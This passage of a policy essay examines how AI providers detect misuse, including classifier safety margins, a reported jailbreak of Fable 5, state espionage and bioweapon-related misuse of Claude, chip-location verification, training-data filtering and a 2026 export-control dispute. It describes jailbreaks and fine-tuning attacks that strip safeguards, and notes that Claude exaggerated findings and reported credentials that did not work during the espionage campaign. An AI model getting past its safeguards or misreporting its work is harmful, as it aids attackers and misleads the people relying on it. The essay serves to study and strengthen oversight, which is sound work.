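When the classifiers block a request, the user sees a notice and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

In the two middle groups, the harm depends mostly on who is asking and with whose permission, which a classifier usually can't determine. Anthropic responded by blocking much more than it believes is dangerous. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and the company knows that many of the requests it blocks are harmless. It calls this band of probably harmless requests a "safety margin", and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wider margin catches more of the harmful requests that look nearly innocent. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because one that changes the classifiers' results only slightly is likely to get only a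 harmless request through.

Nuclear inspectors may do the opposite and accept missing small losses of nuclear material to keep false alarms rare. This is reasonable, because a false alarm at an enrichment plant can lead to a dispute with a government, while a false alarm from Fable 5's classifiers usually gives the user a slightly worse answer.

Anthropic's caution especially affected biologists. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it thought misuse in that field could be catastrophic. In its early data, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Tech Jack Solutions, but an average over all users is little guide to how often they interrupt people who work on viruses or network security every day.

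Anthropic loosened the system in September with Fable 5.1. Kelly reports on the blog of the software vendor Waxell that people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity protections. Kelly describes this as a fall in false positives, but a count of interventions can't show whether more harmful requests also got through.

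### What the 99% figure measures

The export-control order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's protections. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code.

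Anthropic nevertheless trained another classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the protections before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

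The figure measures how well one classifier performs against one known technique, which Anthropic considers minor. It doesn't cover unreported techniques or measure the share of malicious users the company catches. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. As of 30 June, nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, but outside experts were still looking.

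A small failure rate can also matter when a user keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts would give a 63% chance that at least one worked. But those attempts would also set off about 99 alarms, which a provider could see by reviewing the account's history.

Anthropic has proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of jailbreaks. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak's score can therefore fall as existing tools improve. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021, would have scored highly at the time but would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

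### A hundred conversations in a billion

Frequent mistakes are tolerable in a classifier that only blocks answers, but investigating a customer takes a person's time, and banning one unfairly does real harm. Suppose a provider handles a billion conversations, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector flags 99% of the malicious ones and 0.1% of the harmless ones. That produces 99 true alarms and about a million false ones, so only about one alarm in 10,000 is genuine. At five minutes each, checking them all would take one person about 40 years of full-time work.

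The detector is accurate by most standards, but harmless conversations outnumber malicious ones ten million to one. Even if it raised only a tenth as many false alarms, there would still be 100,000.

Investigators can do much better by looking at accounts instead of single conversations. Suppose the billion conversations come from 10 million accounts with 100 each, and five of those accounts hold all the malicious conversations, 20 apiece. Suppose also that investigators look only at accounts with five or more flags. The result depends on how the false flags and malicious conversations are distributed.

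| Assumption | Malicious accounts found | Innocent accounts to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| False flags fall on accounts at random | All 5 | About 1 |
| As many false flags overall, but 10,000 accounts belong to people such as security testers, for whom the detector flags 10% of harmless conversations | All 5 | About 9,800 |
| False flags fall at random, but the attackers spread their 100 malicious conversations over 100 accounts | None | About 1 |

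The second assumption is more realistic than the first, because somebody who tests networks for a living will set off the same alarm repeatedly. Investigating 9,800 accounts would take a lot of work, but far less than checking a million conversations.

The last row shows why providers look for links between accounts, such as shared equipment or payment details. If investigators could tie the attackers' 100 accounts together, they would find 99 flagged conversations in one group. They would also have to allow for the group's size, because a company with 5,000 employees on the system would collect about 500 false flags by chance, though from half a million conversations. In one real case, Anthropic used shared hosting to connect about 70 seemingly independent news websites to a single account run by a French advertising agency.

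Investigators can also start by choosing which customers to examine. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with the potential for harm. In the example, suppose investigators had reason to concentrate on 100,000 conversations that included 50 of the malicious ones. The same detector would raise about 50 true alarms and 100 false ones, so a third of the alarms would be genuine. But this approach misses people whom nobody suspects, and it puts many innocent scientists under suspicion because of where they work.

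### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected one of the best-documented cases of a state misusing a hosted model, a cyber espionage campaign that it made public that November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

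Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target and preparing an attack, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported obtaining login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results, which slowed the group down somewhat.

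Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. At its peak, the attack made several requests a second, far more than a person could type. Anthropic took ten days to map it, banning accounts as it found them and warning victims and the authorities. The report gives no start date, so outsiders can't tell whether detection took days or months.

By then, the group had stolen data from some of its targets, and there were signs that it had passed its access on to other teams. Closing the Claude accounts couldn't remove those teams from the victims' networks.

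### What companies found in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One investigation began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. The work was to take place at a military institute. Investigators followed up and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The research continued after the bans, and Claude later helped edit some of its written results.

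Anthropic also found that a researcher outside the United States had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on its stronger models had limited the researcher to two of its weakest models, so Anthropic judges that the help was mostly clerical. Its own investigations also exposed a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The protections blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and the group got as far as test-firing a rocket. The test appears to have failed, since the group asked Claude to explain the failure within hours of the launch.

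A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce propaganda for a local radio station, which broadcast it daily. Anthropic learned of this from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project that tracks the Russian mercenary group.

Several hacking operations did serious damage before Anthropic stopped them. The activist hacker with the stolen keys broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, many of them connected with European politics, and published a service that let people look up a political movement's supporters by name. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Criminals stole over a terabyte of data from a technology provider and published it online to force the company to pay.

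OpenAI's recent reports deal largely with covert propaganda, much of which reached few people. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that attacked American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest of the six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads. It didn't disclose how it found the accounts or how long they had been active. OpenAI discovered a Russian campaign built around a fake research institute in Israel when it looked into some AI-generated social media posts. This campaign also seems to have had a small audience, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

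Another Russian operation, which OpenAI announced on 8 October, spread much further. The operators ran a false think tank in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that this was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that it placed in Category Five. The operators claimed to have used a fake official email address in May, which would mean the operation began more than four months before the announcement. OpenAI mostly saw them writing reports to a superior, and much less often the propaganda.

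Google can find misuse without seeing the requests behind it. Its threat team investigates break-ins at other organisations and also studies how people use its own Gemini models, according to the May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). That month, the team reported its first case of an attacker with an exploit that it believes was developed with AI and that targeted an unknown software flaw. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks discovering it may have prevented that. The November edition reported that attackers were increasingly using groups of autonomous AI agents.

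### Days for the provider, hours for the attacker

AI companies can act much faster than nuclear inspectors. A classifier can stop a request before the user gets an answer, and Anthropic trained its new classifier for Fable 5 in less than three weeks. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the 2025 espionage campaign. By comparison, the IAEA's deadline for detecting a diversion of highly enriched uranium is one month, and inspectors had gone 17 months without checking Iran's stock. A provider can also look at its own logs or close an account without the suspect's permission.

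An AI company may see someone planning an influence campaign, while a social media company usually notices the campaign once the posts are circulating. Anthropic broke up a network of 70 news websites before it had built a real audience. Users also reveal a good deal about themselves, and one told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state.

Whether a provider detects misuse fast enough depends on how quickly the harm happens. Turning highly enriched uranium metal into bomb parts takes at least a week. In one break-in that Anthropic describes, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A provider that noticed the next day would be too late, even though it would be far quicker than any nuclear inspector. Providers have a better chance of catching slower projects in time, such as weeks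 of virus research or months of work on a missile.

A user who loses access still has whatever the model already produced. A consultant for Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform runs on local computers with a different model, so the ban had no effect on it. The group in Yemen had also built simulation tools that work without Claude.

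### Misuse that nobody has counted

These are only the cases that somebody caught. A nuclear inspector can compare findings with the total amount of material a country declares, but an AI provider has no such total because customers don't declare the misuse they plan. A company that bans 50 malicious accounts in a year may have missed ten others or several thousand.

Companies also mostly report on themselves, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report were the most notable and novel it had found and aren't typical. Companies have an interest in showing that their monitoring works, and good security reasons to keep the details private.

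Companies can report only the misuse they detect, which makes some encouraging findings hard to interpret. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved its Fable or Mythos models. Strong classifiers may have pushed attackers towards weaker models, as happened with the bird flu researcher. But Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of the nine months the report covers, and people who misused it successfully may have been better at escaping notice. Similarly, most of the influence campaigns that companies describe reached few people, but an undetected campaign would be missing from the reports however many people it reached.

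People also disagree about what to count as misuse. Anthropic's biological classifier largely allowed two projects on venoms and toxins because the company designed it to keep novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were working on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't both permit the benefits and prevent the harm in such fields, since it can't reliably identify what the user intends. The company would offer the most advanced biological abilities only to people it has vetted.

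### How to measure what companies miss

Companies can look for missed misuse by reading a random sample of the conversations that the detector did not flag, much as inspectors check a random sample of uranium containers. This could work for common abuses such as fraud, but not for very rare ones. Suppose the detector in the earlier example had caught only 50 of the 100 malicious conversations. A reviewer who read a million unflagged conversations would have about a 5% chance of finding any of the other 50.

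Planted tests would be more informative. An independent team could open accounts as ordinary customers do and run harmless imitations of misuse campaigns, without warning the company's monitoring staff. The testers would know how many campaigns they had planted, whereas no one knows the total for real misuse. If the company found 80 out of 100, its detection rate for campaigns of that kind would probably lie between 71% and 87%. The testers could also record how long each campaign ran and how much it achieved before the company noticed. To measure false accusations, they would need to run legitimate projects that look suspicious and count how many the company banned.

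Testers can plant only the kinds of misuse campaign they think of, and a foreign intelligence service may hide its campaign better than they do. Even so, such a test would cover more than CAISI's work on Fable 5. Testing a model's protections can show how hard the model is to jailbreak, but not whether the company would notice a customer who misuses it slowly over several months.

Evidence from real attacks could also help estimate how much misuse a provider catches. Police, security firms and victims discover some attacks without the AI company's help, and can sometimes establish which model the attacker used. Suppose they identify 50 malicious accounts at one provider, whose own monitoring had already found 20 of them. That would suggest the provider catches about 40% of such accounts. If its monitoring had found 200 malicious accounts in total, the true number would be roughly 500. The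 true catch rate would be lower if outsiders mostly find careless attackers, because the provider probably finds those most easily too.

Both methods need an auditor with access to the company's records. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that governments require frontier developers to bring in external evaluators, disclose incidents on an ongoing basis and answer to the government. Those duties would cover an audit of misuse detection if the evaluators could test the monitoring as well as the model. The auditor would also need the right to publish any failures it found without the company's approval.

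## What can be checked when a model runs abroad

An auditor can test how well a provider detects misuse only if the provider keeps records and lets the auditor see them. When the computers are in another country, the government there may influence both. If the recipient holds the model's weights, the provider may have no records.

A verifier might want to know where the chips are, what computation they run, and what people use the model for. The evidence gets weaker in that order. An inspector can count chips. Instruments can measure the power a computation uses and the data it sends between chips, though an owner can try to disguise the computation. The purpose may show only in the text of the requests, or only the people who wrote them may know it. Whether something is misuse depends mostly on its purpose, so evidence about the chips reveals the least about misuse, even though it is the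 most reliable.

### Where the chips are

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-tech and a high-tech way to keep track of chips. In the low-tech one, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips against a register, and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could start immediately in any country that admitted the inspectors. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips. Secret sites may be hard to find, and several small sites can increasingly work together as one.

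The high-tech version checks a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than four milliseconds, the chip must be less than 400 km away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in China. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer than it is, because the signal can't travel any faster.

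Somebody could defeat this check by extracting the chip's key and putting it in another device. That device could answer the server from Singapore while the real chip worked in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart therefore think remote checks probably need chips with better protection against tampering. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had built software that estimates a chip's location from such response delays. Installing it was optional, and a smuggler would have no reason to do so.

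Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had reached China illegally in 2024. Such a wide range suggests how little anyone can learn without a register. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny in Washington, agreed deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion, and that some of the chips may have ended up in China. In November 2026, the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considered the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

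Even a perfect register would not show who uses a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia over the internet without moving anything across a border. To address this, the Department of Commerce now requires a licence, under the same American rule, to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive.

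Chip sellers and data centres have to investigate who owns their customers, so the rule depends largely on company records. It also exempts systems that recommend products or social media posts. To apply that exemption, someone has to confirm that a customer is running a shop's recommendations and not training a chatbot, and a location check can't show this.

### What the chips compute

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, three technical and three that rely on people, each of which would provide separate evidence. The paper distinguishes, as nuclear inspectors do, between checking what a state declares and looking for what it has left out.

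One technical layer uses security features inside the chip. The chip starts only with approved software, keeps the data it is processing in a sealed part of its memory, and signs a record of what it ran. Companies already use some of these features to protect their data from hackers. Using them to catch a government is harder, because the government may control the building, have years to attack the hardware, and distrust the foreign manufacturer that built the features. Baker and colleagues also list unsolved technical problems, and some existing chips might need replacing.

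In another layer, a device on the cables between chips copies the data passing through, and a computer that both sides trust checks whether the data match the job the operator declared. A third uses sensors, such as power meters, to estimate a site's total computing. The verifier then reruns small parts of the declared jobs on separate, trusted machines to see whether the results match. If the declared jobs are genuine and account for nearly all the computing, too little remains for a large secret job.

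Accounting for a data centre's chip-hours resembles a material balance, and it works much better for detecting training than misuse. Suppose a data centre has 35,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the AI Diffusion Framework, would occupy the whole site for about 33 days, which would be very hard to leave out of the accounts. In a 30-day month, the site has 25.2 million chip-hours available. If the verifier could account for them with an error of 0.2%, the standard that the IAEA expects at enrichment plants, one standard deviation would be about 50,000 chip-hours. A server with eight chips can run a large open-weight model and uses 5,760 chip-hours a month. Hackers could use eight such servers all month, and the 46,080 chip-hours they used would still be within the normal error.

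Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller ones. The proposals would cover training a frontier model and offering it to the public on a large scale, but usually not the activities of a single hacking team or a small government office.

Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler limit on what a site can do. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text answers but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange in a big training run. The operator wouldn't have to show anyone its software. But the limit is designed to let people keep running models at the site, which is how most misuse happens.

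They also describe a secure processor that sits beside each chip and takes snapshots of its memory, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024, they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and attach it to existing chips. But they warned that most of the methods they reviewed would need years of research before anyone could use them.

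### What people use the model for

Scher and Thiergart write that it is difficult to monitor how a finished model is used because the verifier has to know about every copy. They suggest guarding the weights so well that they can't leave a particular data centre, and then watching that data centre closely.

At such a site, signed hardware records might prove that the machines were running the model version the supplier had approved, with its classifiers switched on, so the supplier would not have to rely on the host's assurance. But the records would not reveal whether a user had got past the classifiers with a jailbreak or spread a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests.

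People can report misuse that instruments such as power meters can't detect. For example, an engineer might tell an inspector that another team is writing malware. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively ready to use, but can't say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A secret training run at a large data centre would need many engineers and technicians, while misusing a model may take only five people in an intelligence service, all vetted for loyalty.

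| Method | What it can establish | How ready it is | Could it reveal misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and inspections | Where declared chips are | Could start now, if the host country agrees | No |
| Remote location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Early versions exist, but chips need better security | No |
| Records signed by the chip | Which software and model ran | Some features exist, but not proven against a state | Only indirectly, by showing whether protections were on |
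| Devices on data-centre networks | Whether the work matches what the operator declared | Needs development | Only if they also examine the requests |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the total computing adds up | Needs development | No |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whatever staff know and will tell | Could start soon | Yes, if somebody talks |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies or intercepts pick up | In use for other purposes | Yes, but other countries may not trust the evidence |

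Classifiers that read requests could reveal misuse more regularly than people can, and Scher and Thiergart include them among their methods. The classifiers would work the same way abroad as at a provider's own data centre, provided the host accepted them and could not send requests to another copy of the model.

### The Gulf agreements

The United States has approved large chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia and published some of the conditions. In May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Emirati company G42 is building it with American partners. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, put the capacity planned for 2026 at 200 megawatts.

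The Commerce Department said the campus's computing power would be reserved for big American cloud companies and other approved providers, and promised stricter checks on customers' identities. Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, also promised that Emirati organisations buying the technology would follow physical and cybersecurity rules. He said these would involve regular audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments (The National, 2025). The aim was to protect chips and technology from "diversion or unauthorised access".

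The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls the arrangement a "gold standard", as supporters call the country's 2009 nuclear agreement. Anybody can read the inspection rules that go with the nuclear agreement, but the public knows much less about the AI conditions. In November 2025, the United States allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made this conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but didn't spell them out. Two months later, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of making them public.

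In July 2026, the United States relaxed its rules for the Emirates. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration* (2026) lists who can now receive advanced AI chips there without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies can, but state-owned companies and government contractors don't qualify automatically.
- G42 and its cloud company Core42 can until 6 April 2027. To keep the privilege after that, they have to become American companies or apply for a new approval.
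- Some American companies and their Emirati subsidiaries can. Global Sanctions' *US eases UAE export controls* (2026) names Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI.

Other buyers in the Emirates still need a licence, and American export officers stationed in the country watch for diversion. The Emirati commitments that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) highlighted in its announcement were about investing in American data centres.

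These conditions cover who gets the chips, who rents them and whether they are moved. Two others address misuse more directly. Approved buyers remain subject to American rules against exports for certain purposes, such as making chemical or biological weapons, although the July change lifted some restrictions related to missiles. American guidance from May 2025, summarised by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, also warns foreign companies against training models for customers from China or other embargoed countries if those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A company that does so may lose access to American technology even if it has broken no export law.

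None of these published terms sets general limits on what people may ask a model to do, or requires anyone to check. Suppose a government agency in the Emirates used its own chips to run a downloaded model that identified critics of the government from their social media posts. The agency would have received the chips legally, kept them in the country and served no Chinese customers, so an auditor who checked these things would find no violation. The confidential requirements may go further, but other governments can't copy or assess terms they haven't seen.

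If the agency instead used a model hosted by an American company, the company might notice. But with local processing on terms like OpenAI's, the company would have few logs to search.

### Why governments refuse to be watched

A foreign government can have honest reasons to refuse logging. A health ministry's requests may contain patients' records, and a trade ministry's may reveal what it would concede in a negotiation. If the provider is American, both ministries have to consider whether American officials could obtain the logs.

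The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see this as a general obstacle to arms control. A state wants enough access to be sure that its rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a war, so the rival refuses. On their account, arms control is rare because few arrangements provide enough assurance without exposing too much.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the theory to AI. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. To check that a run is below the limit, inspectors might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. They would also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computers, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work.

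Better technology may not solve this, because an AI system that is good at finding violations is also good at finding secrets. It could combine harmless-looking reports with satellite pictures and job advertisements to work out when a laboratory will finish its next model. It could also reanalyse old data years later. Daley expects a vicious circle in which states release less data because they fear such analysis, the missing data create doubt, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections.

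His historical example is the 1963 negotiation over a nuclear test ban. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Each side based its number on how much doubt it could tolerate, not on a technical calculation. They also had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

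Daley wants systems that separate proof of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state verify what inspectors collected and kept. He calls this filterability. He cites research that reduced information leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers the approach unproven against a determined state.

The conflict is worse for misuse than in Daley's example. The size of a training run is one number, and an operator might be able to prove it without revealing what the model learned. But the evidence of misuse is usually the text of the requests, which a ministry wants to keep private. Enrichment is also easier to monitor without revealing secrets, since a monitor on the outside of a pipe doesn't expose the design of the centrifuges.

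Cryptography allows some checks without revealing private data. Lawfare describes methods that let one party run an agreed program on its own data and prove the result to another party. For example, a ministry could run an agreed misuse classifier on its logs and prove to the supplier that the classifier had raised three serious alerts.

The supplier would need to know whether the three alerts were genuine, which normally means reading the conversations. The ministry could refuse to share them, or show them to a panel that both sides trust. The proof would also cover only the logs the ministry put into the program, so the supplier would need hardware records to show that none were missing. And before the two governments could agree on a classifier, they would have to agree on what counts as misuse, which they might do for nerve gas but probably not for surveillance of the opposition.

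### Protection that travels with the weights

Checking is hardest when a model's weights are published, because no provider logs its use and the weights cannot be recalled. A verifier could still look for large groups of chips, but not for one server among millions. Any protection has to be built into the model itself.

Most such protections are easy to remove. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that existing methods fail after at most several hundred steps of further training. They instead tried to keep the model from learning dangerous material by removing text about it from the training data.

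They first searched the data for terms linked to potentially dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small AI model during the final stage to keep harmless documents that the stricter filter would have removed. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. They then trained several models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

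The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a public set of questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% by guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also measured the probability a model gave each answer when it couldn't see the other options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test, but on unrelated subjects they did about as well as an unfiltered model.

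The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as earlier methods had lasted. Ordinary further training, such as a company might do to adapt a model to its own work, didn't bring the knowledge back either. The same kind of training quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful topics.

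Each ten-thousand-step attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. The extra text came to less than 0.1% of the model's original training text. The result shows that filtering can hinder an amateur with a small budget. A government could spend thousands of times more, and the study didn't test an attack on that scale.

Filtering also failed to stop models from answering well when the researchers supplied the missing information with the question, as a search tool might. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that somebody who can find the information with a search tool could also read it without the model. This is somewhat reassuring for isolated facts, but less so if the hard part is working out how to combine them.

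The models were small, and answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon. The method also works better for some dangers than others. A model can write good emails or Python without having read about dangerous viruses, but much of the knowledge needed to fix a software flaw can also be used to exploit it, so removing that knowledge would make the model a much worse programming tool.

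For biology, filtering could still make it safer to share models abroad. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give a filtered model access to a database of the removed knowledge only when it is working for trusted users. A supplier could hand over the filtered weights for general use and keep the database on its own computers. A foreign vaccine laboratory would apply for access, and the supplier would log the requests most likely to cause a catastrophe without seeing other users' requests.

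### A trial in a foreign data centre

Researchers have mostly studied these methods one at a time or in theory. A trial in a working data centre abroad could show whether a supplier can detect misuse there without reading everything. A thousand chips would be enough if the supplier and the host government both agreed to let a team of testers try to misuse the model undetected.

The testers would move some chips and start an undeclared training run. On the hosted model, they would plant imitation misuse campaigns and suspicious-looking legitimate projects, as in a test of a provider's own monitoring. The inspectors would know that violations might occur, but not when or how many. They would look for misuse under three arrangements:

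- They see only hardware records and network measurements.
- A classifier also reads the requests inside sealed hardware, and the inspectors see only the category and severity of each alert.
- A joint panel can read the full text behind any alert.

Suppose the testers ran 50 misuse campaigns under each arrangement, and the inspectors found 45 with the full text and 20 with alerts alone. The true detection rates would probably lie between 79% and 96% with the full text and between 28% and 54% with alerts alone. That would be enough to show that protecting privacy by withholding the full text made inspectors miss much more misuse. The inspectors should also record how long each detection took, because Daley warns that finding a violation only after somebody has copied the model is too late to prevent anything.

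A separate team should try to extract secrets from everything the inspectors collected. If the team could work out from the hardware records alone what the host's ministries were doing, few governments would accept even the least intrusive arrangement. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US &amp; China to pace AI* recommends that the testers control the test plan and publish negative findings. That would matter because the supplier and the host might both prefer to announce a success.

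Verification methods can be tested before governments agree on a treaty, as they were for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of its verification system. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) wants technical work on AI verification to start even if an agreement looks unlikely, and proposes an exchange between experts. Daley thinks two decades is too long for AI and suggests short rounds of testing, which could begin with countries running their own exercises.

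If inspectors caught nearly as much misuse from alerts alone as from the full text, a supplier could offer hosted models abroad on terms that a cautious government might accept. If they needed the full text, the supplier would have to find recipients willing to let outsiders read some of their requests. If they missed most campaigns even with the full text, hosting a dangerous model abroad would depend largely on trusting the host. A good result would apply only to hosts that kept the equipment running, not to copies of other models on private machines.

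## How long a powerful model can be withheld

A supplier that can't check how people abroad use a model can still withhold it from them. This delays their access until they get an equally capable model from someone else, and the delay is useful only if defenders use the time. In June 2026, the US government tried withholding Anthropic's two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
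|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars all foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

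### Why every user lost access

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, News Times (2026) reports. The US government had never used export controls to stop a commercial AI model already in public use.

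Anthropic could have complied by blocking only foreigners, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A provider usually knows a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, but none of these establishes citizenship. A British engineer in Boston may have an American bank card, and an American on holiday may connect from Lisbon. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and it could not have checked all their passports that evening.

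When the department relaxed the order on 26 June, it stopped using nationality to decide who could use Mythos 5. It approved a list of organisations and gave access to their foreign employees as well as Anthropic's, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). A provider can enforce such a list because it already knows which organisation holds each account. But the department had not vetted the individual employees, so it was trusting the organisations to supervise them.

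### The government's reasons

Lutnick didn't explain the danger in his letter. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The next day David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak in Fable 5, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The partner was Amazon. A person close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything, and said officials had given it no details and told it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

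The two sides also disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports officials' claim that Amazon and five other companies found a way to reach Mythos 5's full hacking abilities through Fable 5. Anthropic says the technique exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known.

Concern about China may have been another reason for the order. One unnamed source in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) says the White House suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. How officials came to suspect this is unclear, and Anthropic says they never raised it. If the suspicion was right, Anthropic had already failed to keep Mythos within a small group before the order.

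### What weaker models could do

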